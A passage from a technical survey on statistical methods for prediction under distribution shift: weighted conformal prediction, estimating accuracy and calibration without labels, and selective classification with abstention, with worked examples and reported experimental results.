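With ordinary calibration data, the typical error in a threshold's coverage shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of calibration examples. Halving the error takes four times as many examples. In a November 2026 paper, Pournaderi proves that the weighted distribution of scores, from which the threshold comes, converges at this rate exactly when the chi-squared divergence between target and source is finite:

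$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[w(x)^2\bigr]-1<\infty$$

This quantity is zero when nothing has shifted, and it grows as the weights become more uneven. For the two hospitals it is 1.78. As a rule of thumb, $m$ weighted examples are as informative as $m/(1+\chi^2)$ unweighted ones. This is how the previous section got 360 for 1,000 scans.

The rate does not depend on the largest possible weight. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and target inputs are more common near 0. If the weight is $\tfrac23x^{-1/3}$, it is unbounded, but the divergence is only 1/3, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of about 750. If the weight is $\tfrac12x^{-1/2}$, which rises a little faster near 0, the divergence is infinite and the usual rate no longer holds. Both shifts look mild. The lowest hundredth of the range holds 1% of source inputs, compared with 5% of target inputs in the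 first case and 10% in the second.

Convergence can be much slower when the divergence is infinite. For example, Pournaderi finds that if the share of source inputs with a weight above $t$ falls in proportion to $t^{-1.5}$, and the scores meet a further condition, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as many examples. The usual safety margins are then too small. An engineer cannot tell from the data alone whether the divergence is infinite, because any finite sample of weights has a finite average square.

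These results are for exact weights, but Pournaderi also examines estimated ones. Coverage can vary less with estimated weights than with exact weights if the estimates come from a correct model with a fixed number of parameters, fitted partly on the calibration inputs. This happens because the fitted weights partly correct for chance imbalances in the calibration set.

### Clipping the weights

A simple remedy is to cap every weight at a maximum $B$. Wang and Goel build the cap into the learning step. They choose the capped weight function that minimises

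$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[w(x)^2\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_t\bigl[w(x)\bigr],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over target inputs. Up to a constant, this equals half the average squared error of the weights, so one can minimise it without knowing the true weights.

The cap introduces a bias, because the clipped weights give too little importance to the inputs that have become much more common. Exact weights average 1 over the source, so the size of the bias is

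$$\Delta_B=1-\mathbb{E}_s\bigl[\min(w(x),B)\bigr],$$

and one can estimate it from source inputs and the learned weights. Wang and Goel then raise the intended coverage by this amount. With the weight $\tfrac12x^{-1/2}$ from above, $\Delta_B$ is $1/(4B)$. A cap of 5 requires a user who wants 90% coverage to aim for 95%, and a cap of 25 requires 91%.

The resulting prediction sets are larger. If the clipped inputs have ordinary scores, the extra coverage was unnecessary. Apart from estimation errors, the guarantee only limits the excess to $2\Delta_B$, so actual coverage could be anywhere from 90% to 100% with a cap of 5, or from 90% to 92% with a cap of 25. But the required number of calibration examples grows with the square of the cap, $B^2$. The guarantee also assumes that the true weight function belongs to the family from which the method chooses. If it does not, coverage can fall short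 by an amount that nobody can estimate.

Wang and Goel tested clipping on wildlife photographs from new camera locations, aiming for 80% coverage and repeating the experiment 30 times. Ordinary conformal prediction averaged well below 80% coverage. Weighted prediction averaged close to 80% with or without clipping, but coverage varied least across repetitions with clipping. The results depended on the cap, and caps of 40 and 80 led to significant undercoverage.

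### Kernel matching and refusal

Laghuvarapu and colleagues use kernel mean matching, which doesn't need a classifier. It chooses weights that make the source inputs as similar as possible to the target inputs. It measures similarity by maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the average-similarity measure described earlier for detecting shifts. Every weight must lie between 0 and a cap, which was 30 in their experiments, and the weights must average about 1.

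They bound the resulting coverage error using three terms. The first is proportional to the remaining discrepancy, the second depends on how well the chosen similarity measure can represent the scores, and the third is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\hat n}$, where $\hat n$ is the effective sample size. A good match therefore isn't enough if a few examples carry most of the weight. The bound explains this trade-off but is too loose to serve as a guarantee, because even with an effective sample size of 10,000, the third term alone is about 6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

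If some target inputs are unlike anything in the source data, no set of moderate weights can make the source match the target. Laghuvarapu and colleagues therefore add a version that makes no predictions for part of the target data.

1. Give every target input a second weight between 0 and 1 that says how much to include it, and require these weights to average at least one half.
2. Choose the source weights and the inclusion weights together, so that the weighted source matches the included part of the target.
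3. Keep the target inputs with high inclusion weights and refuse the others.
4. Match the source to the inputs that remain, and compute the weighted threshold as usual.

The method was tested on five drug discovery tasks. In each, the target set was the 15% of molecules that differed most from the average molecule in the dataset. The table shows the average gap between intended and actual coverage, in percentage points, for intended levels from 50% to 90%.

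| Property to predict | No weights | Classifier weights | Kernel matching | Kernel matching with refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes mutations | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Toxic in laboratory tests | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Enters the brain | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| Toxic to the heart | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Inhibits HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Classifier weights did worse than no weights on the HIV task. Kernel matching did better than no weights on every task, but much of the gain came from refusing to give prediction sets for half of the test molecules. The last column covers only the molecules the method kept, which may have been easier. Refusing half is arbitrary and does not ensure that the rest overlap with the source. On the brain task, the gap was still 21 points.

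### Avoiding the full weight in high dimensions

Joshi and colleagues (2025) proposed likelihood-ratio regularised quantile regression, which avoids estimating a separate weight for every input. The method, described in *Sketched Calibration*, trains a function that gives each input its own threshold. For 90% coverage, the training loss penalises a threshold that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high. A second penalty adapts the function to the target. It involves the weights only through one-dimensional summaries, which can be estimated from unlabelled inputs because the weighted average of any function over the source equals its unweighted average over the target.

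The guarantee, however, becomes approximate. Coverage can miss the intended level by errors that vanish as the samples grow. In Wang and Goel's test on wildlife photographs, the method's coverage averaged close to 80% but varied more than coverage with clipped weights.

*Sketched Calibration* computes the weights from a short summary of each input. If the shift mostly affects features unrelated to the label, the summary can leave them out. In the simulation in which 38% of target inputs got infinite sets, a one-number summary reduced that share to 8%. Average coverage was 92.3%, against an intended 90%.

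A summary that omits relevant information can undo the correction. If the summary of a scan does not record whether it is blurred, the two hospitals look identical, every weight is 1, and coverage falls back to 70%, the same as with the unweighted threshold. The shift in the inputs then appears as a change in the probability of each label given the summary. The paper calls the average size of this change the leakage and proves that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ minus the leakage. Measuring the leakage in a real target would require labeled data from that target.

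### PAC prediction sets

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") prediction set has at least the intended coverage for, say, 95% of calibration sets, so the guarantee applies to the threshold that a user deploys. Park, Dobriban and colleagues (2022) construct such sets under covariate shift, according to Pournaderi's September 2026 study.

1. Find an upper limit $B$ for the weights.
2. Keep each calibration example with probability $w(x)/B$ and discard the others. The examples that remain are a random sample from the target distribution.
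3. Use the binomial distribution to choose the lowest threshold that, with 95% confidence, misses no more than the tolerated share of target cases.

The method discards most of the calibration data, keeping only $m/B$ examples on average. If 2,000 examples shrink to 100 and the intended coverage is 95%, the threshold may miss only one of the 100, instead of five. With fewer than 59 examples, no finite threshold is safe. Because the examples are discarded at random, two analysts with the same data get different sets.

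Pournaderi tested this method with exact weights on the subgroup example from the previous section, where the largest weight is 21. The table shows how much wider the typical interval was than the one from the plain weighted threshold. The last column is for a weighted threshold that uses all the calibration data and includes Pournaderi's safety margin.

| Calibration examples | Random discarding | Random discarding with clipped weights | Weighted threshold with margin |
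|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37% | 12% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| 20,000 | 8% | 8% | 5% |

All three methods kept the share of failing calibration sets at or below 5%, apart from simulation error. Clipping helps most when data are scarce. With 2,000 examples and a largest weight of 51, random discarding without clipping left only about 39 examples, so it usually returned infinite intervals.

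If the weights are uncertain, a range for each weight can replace the exact value. Pournaderi's version gives each calibration example its lowest plausible weight if the threshold covers it, and its highest otherwise. The guarantee holds as long as the true weights lie within the ranges. This method also makes the prediction sets larger, and reliable ranges are hard to obtain for inputs with many dimensions.

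### A Bayesian version

Lou and Luo treat the target's distribution of scores as uncertain and simulate many plausible versions of it. For each version, they multiply the weight of every calibration example by a random number with an average of 1 and rescale the results to sum to 1. They find the lowest threshold that gives the intended coverage in that version. For deployment, they use a threshold high enough for 95% of the simulated versions.

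They compared it with two alternatives on shifted data, aiming for 90% coverage. The satellite task was to predict the wealth of places in countries absent from the source data, using 747 data splits that passed an overlap check. The table shows how often coverage fell below 90%.

| Task | Bayesian, no weights | Plain weighted threshold | Bayesian, estimated weights | Increase in set size over plain weighting |
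|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated measurements | 92% | 43% | 5.0% | 22% |
| Wealth from satellite images | 29% | 19% | 1.6% | 14% |
| Photographs of clothing | 100% | 45% | 6.5% | 5% |

In a further simulation with only ten calibration examples, the method found no acceptable threshold in 93% of trials and abstained.

Lou and Luo also prove a bound that includes the weight error. With high probability over calibration sets, the share of sets that miss the true label is at most

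$$\alpha+\Delta_w\,\Delta_s+\Delta_{\text{shift}}+\eta_n.$$

Here $\Delta_w$ is the average weight error, and $\Delta_s$ is half the largest difference in coverage between kinds of input at any one threshold. The term $\Delta_{\text{shift}}$ measures changes in the label probabilities, and $\eta_n$ is a sampling error that shrinks as the calibration set grows. In the example of the misjudged blurred scans, $\Delta_w$ was 0.4. If the largest difference in coverage is 20 points, $\Delta_s$ is 0.1 and $\Delta_w \Delta_s$ is 0.04, which equals the 4 points of coverage lost. More accurate weights would reduce this loss, and so would a score that makes coverage more even across inputs.

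The simulated versions treat the estimated weights as exact, which is why the method failed for 28% of calibration sets when the classifier was unsuitable. The bound accounts for the weight error, but a user cannot calculate that error without knowing the true weights.

### When the label probabilities have changed

None of these remedies helps if the probability of a label given an input has changed, as in the earlier hypertension example. Even if the weights are exact, the calibration labels reflect the old probabilities.

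Pournaderi's November 2026 paper uses a small labelled sample from the target as a check, comparing the distribution of the sample's scores with the weighted distribution of the source scores. A significant difference shows that the weights are wrong or the label probabilities have changed. Finding no significant difference proves little, because some changes don't affect the distribution of scores.

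Gravitational-wave searches show how this can matter in practice. Gravitational waves are faint ripples in spacetime from events such as black hole mergers, and several computer programs search noisy detector data for them. In *Improving the Sensitivity of Gravitational Wave Detection with Weighted Conformal Prediction*, Malz, Ashton and Colombo (2026) used a simple classifier to combine the outputs of four programs. They then used conformal prediction, with separate thresholds for signals and noise, to measure how confidently a candidate can be called a signal. They calibrated the method on simulated signals added to data from one observing run and tested it on simulated signals in data from the next run, which followed upgrades to the detectors and software.

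Separate thresholds require weights for each class, $p_t(x\mid y)/p_s(x\mid y)$, which seem impossible to estimate without target labels. Malz and colleagues used the ordinary weights as an approximation. Under covariate shift these are in fact sufficient, because

$$\frac{p_t(x\mid y)}{p_s(x\mid y)}=w(x)\,\frac{p_s(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

and the last factor is the same for every example in a class, so it cancels when one rescales the weights. In tests where Malz and colleagues created covariate shift by resampling, the ordinary weights restored the intended coverage at every strength of shift. Weights based on guessed labels were less reliable.

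Between the two observing runs, weighting improved coverage but left it further below the intended level than chance would explain. Malz and colleagues take this as a sign that the shift was not purely covariate. With a confidence cut-off of 0.5, the method found 61% of the 534 signals without weighting and 84% with it, but false detections also rose from 16 to 106 out of 670 noise events. Malz and colleagues recommend weighting for population studies that need as many signals as possible, and the unweighted method for catalogues that should contain few false entries.

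## Can accuracy and calibration be estimated without labels?

Several methods estimate a model's current accuracy from labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs. Prediction sets and monitors don't provide this estimate, because even a valid prediction set doesn't show how often the model's single best answer is right, and an alarm shows only that something may have changed. No method can estimate accuracy under every kind of shift, so each relies on an assumption, usually about how the model's confidence behaves on the target data.

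### Average confidence

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. If its confidence on 1,000 new scans averages 0.85, the estimate is that it gets 85% of them right. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove that this estimate is correct on average if the model is calibrated in the target. Among cases with confidence $s$, a share $s$ of the answers is then right, and averaging over all cases gives

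$$\mathbb{E}_t[S]=\Pr_t(\text{the answer is right}),$$

where $S$ is the confidence and $t$ marks the target. The estimate can also be correct without calibration, if overconfidence on some cases cancels underconfidence on others. Apart from sampling error, it is never off by more than the expected calibration error (ECE) in the target.

A calibrated model's confidences also show how much accuracy should vary by chance. Suppose a model is 95% confident on half of a batch of 100 scans and 75% confident on the rest. The expected number of right answers is the sum of the confidences, 85. If the errors are independent, the variance is the sum of $S_i(1-S_i)$, where $S_i$ is the confidence on scan $i$, which comes to 11.75. Accuracy on this batch should then fall between about 78% and 92% with 95% probability. In a simulation with calibrated confidences, Kivimäki and colleagues found that such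 intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, even after accuracy had fallen from 90% to 84%.

Many models are already overconfident on source data. A variant called difference of confidences corrects for this by subtracting the fall in average confidence from the source accuracy. If a model has 85% accuracy and 92% average confidence on source data, and its average confidence falls to 86% on target data, the estimated target accuracy is 79%. This estimate will be too high if the model's overconfidence grows with the shift.

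### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed a method in 2022 that replaces the average with a count. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC) works as follows.

1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out labelled source cases.
2. Find the confidence threshold at which the share of source cases below it equals that error rate.
3. Count the target inputs below the same threshold. Their share is the estimated error rate in the target.

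Suppose the model gets 100 of 1,000 source scans wrong. The threshold is set at 0.62 because the model's confidence is below that value on exactly 100 source scans. If its confidence is below 0.62 on 180 of 1,000 target scans, its estimated error rate on the target scans is 18%.

Some answers below the threshold may be right, and some above it may be wrong. Suppose 60 of those 100 source answers are wrong, and the other 40 errors are among the 900 answers above the threshold. The number of answers below the threshold still equals the total number of errors, because the 40 right answers below it offset the 40 wrong ones above it.

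This balance may not hold in the target data. If the error rates on each side of the threshold stay the same, the model gets 60% of the 180 low-confidence scans wrong and 4.4% of the other 820. That makes about 144 errors, so the true error rate is 14%, while ATC estimates 18%. ATC therefore overestimates the error rate when confidence stays as reliable as before. Its estimate can be right if the model also becomes more overconfident, because the model then makes more errors at each level of confidence.

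Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is exact in a simple model with two features. One feature reliably indicates the class, and the other is only correlated with it, as grass is with cows in photographs. If that correlation weakens, accuracy falls and ATC estimates the new accuracy correctly. If the reliable feature also becomes less pronounced in the target data, ATC overestimates accuracy.

The table shows their experimental results after temperature scaling on source data. Each figure is the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. The disagreement method estimates the error rate as the share of inputs on which two separately trained networks give different answers.

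| Shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural changes | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificial damage | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, new kinds within each class | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
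| Objects, new kinds within each class | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Overall, ATC's errors were two to four times smaller than those of earlier methods. It did worst when familiar classes contained kinds of animal or object the network had never seen. An error of 18 points is too large for most decisions, although the other methods did worse.

### Later comparisons

ATC's advantage did not carry over to the small batches and simpler models that Kivimäki and colleagues tested. They simulated covariate shift in data with two features by raising the share of hard cases from 20% to 60%, and estimated accuracy on batches of 500. In one scenario a straight line separated the classes, and in the other the labels depended on distance from a circle. The table shows results for the strongest shift, using either raw or recalibrated confidences for each method, whichever did at least as well as the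 other in these rows.

| Model and scenario | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error after shift | Error of average confidence | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, line | 91.7%; 88.7% | 0.6% | 1.1 points | 6.4 points |
| Random forest, line | 90.2%; 86.4% | 3.0% | 2.9 points | 1.6 points |
| Boosted trees, circle | 92.0%; 87.0% | 0.8% | 1.0 points | 2.5 points |
| Logistic regression, circle | 80.1%; 51.8% | 27.2% | 26.8 points | 32.1 points |

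An error of one point is about as good as possible here, because the accuracy of 500 predictions varies by about that much by chance. Average confidence achieved this error when the model stayed calibrated. When the confidences had been recalibrated on source data, the correlation between the error in this accuracy estimate and the calibration error was at least 0.98 across all models and strengths of shift.

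Logistic regression failed on the circle because it can only produce a straight boundary. It was calibrated on the source data, but under the shift its average confidence stayed near 79% while its accuracy fell to little better than chance. This was pure covariate shift, so a valid assumption about the shift is not enough to estimate accuracy if the model's confidence doesn't distinguish easy cases from hard ones.

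The two sets of experiments probably disagree because the models' confidence behaved differently. Deep networks often become overconfident on unfamiliar images, which makes average confidence too high and offsets ATC's tendency to exaggerate drops in accuracy. When Kivimäki and colleagues simulated a shift that preserved calibration, ATC consistently underestimated accuracy. Without labels, an engineer can't tell which situation applies.

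### Recalibrating before estimating

If average confidence fails because covariate shift has spoiled the model's calibration, importance weights can help restore calibration. *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2024) presents a version of this approach for binary classifiers, called Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE).

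1. Estimate importance weights with a source-or-target classifier, as before.
2. On labelled source cases, learn how often each model score goes with the positive class, counting each case according to its weight.
3. Use this relationship to convert the target scores into new probabilities.
4. From these probabilities, calculate the expected number of right answers.

In the first section's example, a model gives an 80% probability of disease to two equally common kinds of image, which show the disease 90% and 70% of the time. When the second kind grows to nine tenths of such images, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and the weighted share with the disease is

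$$0.5\times0.2\times0.9+0.5\times1.8\times0.7=0.72.$$

PAPE replaces 80% with 72%, the correct accuracy for these images. It uses the new probabilities only to measure performance and leaves the deployed model unchanged. If the new probabilities are calibrated to within a given average error, the accuracy estimate is off by no more than that error, apart from sampling error.

The researchers, most of whom work for the monitoring company NannyML, tested PAPE on US census data with five tasks, including predicting a person's income and employment. They trained models on data from 2015, set up the estimators on data from 2016, and estimated performance on 36,557 batches of 2,000 people from 2017 and 2018. Errors in the table are relative to the chance variation between batches, so one unit is about 0.9 percentage points for a model with 80% accuracy. The last column covers F1, a score that is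 high when a model finds most positive cases and raises few false alarms.

| Estimate | Accuracy, average error | Accuracy, root-mean-square error | F1, average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 2.88 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 2.79 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.80 | 2.56 |
| Confidence recalibrated without weights | 1.08 | 1.75 | 1.03 |
| Weighted source performance | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.07 |
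| PAPE | 0.97 | 1.28 | 0.90 |

Even if the underlying accuracy were known exactly, chance would leave an average error of about 0.8, so PAPE came close to the limit. Its average advantage over unweighted recalibration was only about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The advantage was greater in root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large mistakes. Białek and colleagues also found that PAPE did better than the other methods when performance had changed a lot. ATC was hardly better than assuming no change, although it was not designed for F1.

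Census records have few features, which makes weights easier to estimate than for images or text. PAPE also needs the source and deployment inputs to overlap, and it fails if the probability of a label given an input has changed. Directly weighting the source errors requires the same assumptions, but Białek and colleagues argue that PAPE's use of probabilities instead of right-or-wrong outcomes reduces random error.

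### Choosing a temperature with importance weights

The same weights can improve the confidences that users see. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, choose the temperature $T$ that minimises a weighted Brier score on labelled source cases:

$$\hat T=\arg\min_T\sum_i w(x_i)\sum_k\bigl(p_k(x_i;T)-\mathbb{1}[y_i=k]\bigr)^2$$

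Here $p_k(x_i;T)$ is the model's probability for class $k$ at temperature $T$, and the last term is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise. If the weights are exact and the only shift is covariate shift, the weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the Brier score on the target data. In the two-image example, a temperature of about 1.5 lowers the 80% confidence to 72%.

Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, minimise a weighted ECE instead of the Brier score, because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. Their method, TransCal, also estimates calibration error without target labels. The images with 80% confidence have a weighted accuracy of 72%, so the estimated gap is 8 points. LaSCal makes a similar calculation for label shift. Wang and colleagues developed TransCal after finding that methods for adapting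 a network to new kinds of image raised accuracy but worsened calibration.

Both methods can fail when the estimated weights are wrong. Each paper derives a bound that multiplies the squared error of the source-or-target classifier by $(1+U)^4$, where $U$ is the largest weight. If $U$ is 10, this factor is 14,641. TransCal adds an adjustable parameter and a standard technique for reducing random error. Park and colleagues instead train features that make source and target inputs hard to tell apart. These features may leave out information that affects the label, which is also a risk when computing weights from a short summary of each input.

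The approach can work well when the weights are exact. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) reports that weighted temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.5% to 3% on datasets with constructed shifts.

### Choosing a temperature from estimated accuracy

A temperature is a single number, so one estimated quantity, such as accuracy, can be enough to set it. Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, applies this idea to graph neural networks. Such networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as accounts linked by payments, partly from the features of neighbouring nodes.

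In Bahi's simplified theory with two classes, a node with logit $t$ gets confidence $\sigma(t)$, where $\sigma$ turns a logit into a probability. But the answer is right with probability $\sigma(\kappa t)$, where $\kappa$ depends on how the features and links have changed. Dividing the logits by a temperature of $1/\kappa$ therefore corrects every confidence exactly. For example, if $\kappa$ is 0.5, a node with a logit of 2 has 88% confidence but a 73% chance of being right, and a temperature of 2 lowers its confidence to 73%.

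Bahi's method, STAC, makes two estimates of accuracy without labels, one from ATC and one from how often the answers agree after small random changes to the inputs. It then chooses the temperature at which average confidence equals the lower estimate. In a simulation where accuracy had fallen to 61%, ECE was 10.0% with STAC, 19.1% with the source temperature, and 2.4% with a temperature fitted on target labels.

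On five real graphs, STAC made the model's calibration worse. Bahi added noise to the features and called the result covariate shift, although noise also changes the probability of a label given the observed features. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

| Graph | No adjustment | Source temperature | STAC | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 14.5% | 20.6% | 20.0% | 2.2% |
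| amazon-ratings | 8.5% | 7.5% | 43.2% | 2.4% |
| tolokers | 13.2% | 5.2% | 16.8% | 1.5% |
| minesweeper | 12.3% | 7.2% | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| questions | 2.4% | 0.6% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

The last column shows that one temperature can be enough, so the problem is the accuracy estimate. For amazon-ratings, STAC estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true figure was 38%, and it raised the model's confidences to match that estimate. The unadjusted model's average confidence would have been much closer to the true accuracy. Its ECE was 8.5%, so its average confidence was within about 9 points of it.

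### Using a second model as a reference

Another model can partly make up for missing labels if its probabilities are more trustworthy than the deployed model's. In *Calibration without Ground Truth*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a calibrated but less accurate model to correct an accurate but overconfident one. Their method requires both models' outputs on the same unlabelled inputs.

In one example, the main model predicts the chance that an investment will double. It gives 10% for half of the cases and 70% for the rest, an average of 40%. The reference model always predicts 50% and is known to be calibrated, so the true average must be 50% and the main model can't be calibrated. The smallest correction, measured by squared error, raises the main model's predictions to 20% and 80%.

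This correction lowers the average squared error by 0.01 for any true frequencies in the two halves that average 50%. It can still make some predictions worse. If the true frequencies are 10% and 90%, the correction moves the first half's prediction from 10%, which was right, to 20%, but it improves the other half's prediction by more.

In general, the method searches for the smallest change that makes the two models' predictions compatible. Kong and colleagues prove that a guaranteed improvement exists exactly when no assignment of labels would make both models calibrated. If the main model had predicted 20% and 80%, the method would have changed nothing, even if the true frequency were 50% in both halves.

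They tested the method on language models answering multiple-choice questions. The main models were trained to follow instructions, and the reference models were their base versions, from before that training. The table gives results on MMLU-Redux, which has questions on many subjects.

| Model | Main model's accuracy | Main model's ECE | Reference's ECE | Corrected ECE | ECE with a temperature from labels |
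|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5% | 12.7% | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 70.9% | 25.3% | 2.1% | 13.4% | 3.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 80.3% | 16.6% | 5.3% | 2.2% | 4.5% |

The correction left accuracy almost unchanged and sometimes worked as well as using labels. It helped LLaMA much less, whose reference model was well calibrated but gave many low-confidence answers and so supplied little information. Another label-free method, which fits a temperature on questions where both models give the same answer, lowered LLaMA's ECE to 4.5%.

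Kong and colleagues showed that the correction can work without labels, but they fitted and tested it on different questions from the same benchmark, so they did not show that it still works after a shift. In a new setting, the reference may become overconfident too. The guaranteed improvement shrinks as the reference's calibration error grows, and can disappear. Kong and colleagues suggest checking the reference on a small labelled sample when there is no other reason to trust it.

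### Why a correct average is not enough

An accuracy estimate can be correct even when individual confidences are far off. Suppose that, in both the source and target data, a model has 95% confidence on half of its cases and 65% on the other half, so its average confidence is 80%. The table shows three possible situations, all with 80% accuracy. The last column gives the error rate on the cases the model answers if it abstains whenever its confidence is below 90%.

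| Situation | Right among the 95% cases | Right among the 65% cases | ECE | Error among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 95% | 65% | 0% | 5% |
| Target, ranking lost | 80% | 80% | 15% | 20% |
| Target, ranking reversed | 65% | 95% | 30% | 35% |

The distribution of confidences is the same in every row, so average confidence and ATC can't distinguish these situations. A method that matches average confidence to accuracy would leave the temperature at 1, because the two already agree. But in the target, confidence is either unrelated to whether an answer is right or higher for wrong answers.

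Both failures can occur under covariate shift, because a model can give the same confidence to inputs with different chances of being right. PAPE could detect these failures if its weights were accurate, since it estimates how often the model is right at each score. Even then, it would assign a probability of 72% to both kinds of image in the earlier example, when the correct figures are 90% and 70%.

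With two classes, a single temperature cannot change which cases have the highest confidence, so Bahi also tried a separate temperature for each node, based on its links and how its predictions changed after small disturbances. This barely improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, and a version that ignored the links did about as well.

A more demanding approach, called multicalibration, is to calibrate the model within many groups of source cases before deployment. If the model in the example gave the two kinds of image their separate probabilities of 90% and 70%, a change in their mix would not affect calibration. Białek and colleagues prove a general version of this for covariate shift, but their result requires the groups to capture the change that occurs. They warn that this may take too much computation or be infeasible for inputs with many dimensions.

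## When can a model abstain safely under shift?

Suppose the clinic lets its screening model answer only when the model's confidence is at least 75%, and refers everyone else to a doctor. Only 26% of the new patients test positive. After the EM correction, a patient who tests negative has a 97% chance of being healthy, so the model answers. A patient who tests positive has a 31% chance of being ill, so the model's best answer is "healthy" with 69% confidence, which is below the threshold, and it abstains. The model therefore answers for 74% of the new patients, and the clinic expects about 3% of those answers to be wrong.

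If label shift caused the change, the plan works as intended. Of every 1,000 people, the model classifies 740 as healthy, and only 20 of them are ill. The doctor sees the 260 who tested positive. Without the correction, the model would have classified all 260 as ill, although 180 of them are healthy.

If covariate shift caused the change, one in five patients who test negative is ill, and the model wrongly clears 148 people instead of 20.

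| Probabilities used | Answer rate | Expected error among answered | True error under label shift | True error under covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| EM-corrected | 74% | 3% | 3% | 20% |

In the last case, the clinic makes 260 referrals without lowering its error rate, which it underestimates by a factor of seven.

The clinic can discover the mistake from the referrals, because the doctor's diagnoses are labels. About 20 of them are usually enough to tell the two explanations apart. But these labels cover only patients on whom the model abstained. If something else has changed, such as the severity of the disease, the clinic may still not notice the errors among the patients it cleared.

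### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

At a given answer rate, the error among answered depends on how well the model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare each model with an ideal one that has the same overall accuracy $a$ but ranks every right answer above every wrong one. At answer rate $r$, the ideal model's accuracy among answered is

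$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{a}{r}\right).$$

In the first section's example of 1,000 scans, the model was right on 77% overall. When it answered only 60% of the scans, it got 85% of those answers right. An ideal ranking would have let it answer 60% without error, so the gap was 15 percentage points.

Recalibration does little to close this gap. If a method rescales confidence without changing how cases are ranked, the model answers the same cases at any given answer rate. Temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly when there are more than two classes. But when Rabanser and Papernot tried it on three networks trained on CIFAR-100, it improved calibration and left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most.

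The class-frequency correction can change how cases are ranked, because it adjusts each class differently. The uncorrected screening model has 80% confidence in every answer, so its confidence can't be used to rank cases. The corrected model is more confident in negative results than in positive ones, which is the right order under label shift.

Rabanser and Papernot also measured the gap under shift. It widened as they corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs more heavily, and shift also contributed to it when they tested a cancer detector on tissue slides from a new hospital (the Camelyon17 dataset). They conclude that abstention no longer isolates the easy inputs. The gap would partly widen even if the model ranked its cases equally well, because a less accurate model has more errors to filter out. For example, a model that abstains on a random half of its cases has a gap of 10 points if its accuracy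 is 90%, and 40 points if its accuracy is 60%. Whether the ranking gets worse or only the accuracy falls, more wrong answers reach the user.

### Scores based on likelihood ratios

Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, derive the best possible ranking from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses. The best score is the likelihood ratio

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{\text{right}}(x)}{p_{\text{wrong}}(x)},$$

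where $p_{\text{right}}$ and $p_{\text{wrong}}$ describe how the inputs that the model gets right and wrong are distributed. Among all rules that withhold a given share of the right answers, answering only when this ratio is high lets through the fewest wrong ones.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio is proportional to the odds that the answer is right. Confidence is therefore an equally good score if it matches the true chance of being right for every input. Covariate shift changes the mix of inputs but not that chance for each input, so the ideal order stays the same. Label shift can change the order, as in the screening test.

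Nobody knows the two distributions, so Heng and Soh approximate the ratio with labelled training examples. One of their scores works as follows.

1. Run the classifier on the training examples and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. For a new input, find the $k$ nearest examples in each group, using the features that the network computes.
3. Average the logarithms of the distances within each group, and subtract the average for the "right" group from the average for the "wrong" group.
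4. Answer if the result is above a threshold.

Another version models each group with Gaussian distributions, and a third combines a distance score with a logit-based score. Heng and Soh report that their methods consistently did better than existing scores on image and language tasks with shifted inputs. They use "covariate shift" for any change in the inputs that keeps the same set of classes, such as from photographs to paintings of cats. This is looser than requiring label probabilities to stay the same.

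These scores still depend on the source examples. An input unlike any of them is about equally far from both groups, so its distance score is close to zero no matter how hard it is. A good ranking also doesn't determine which threshold would keep the error rate on answered inputs below a chosen limit.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

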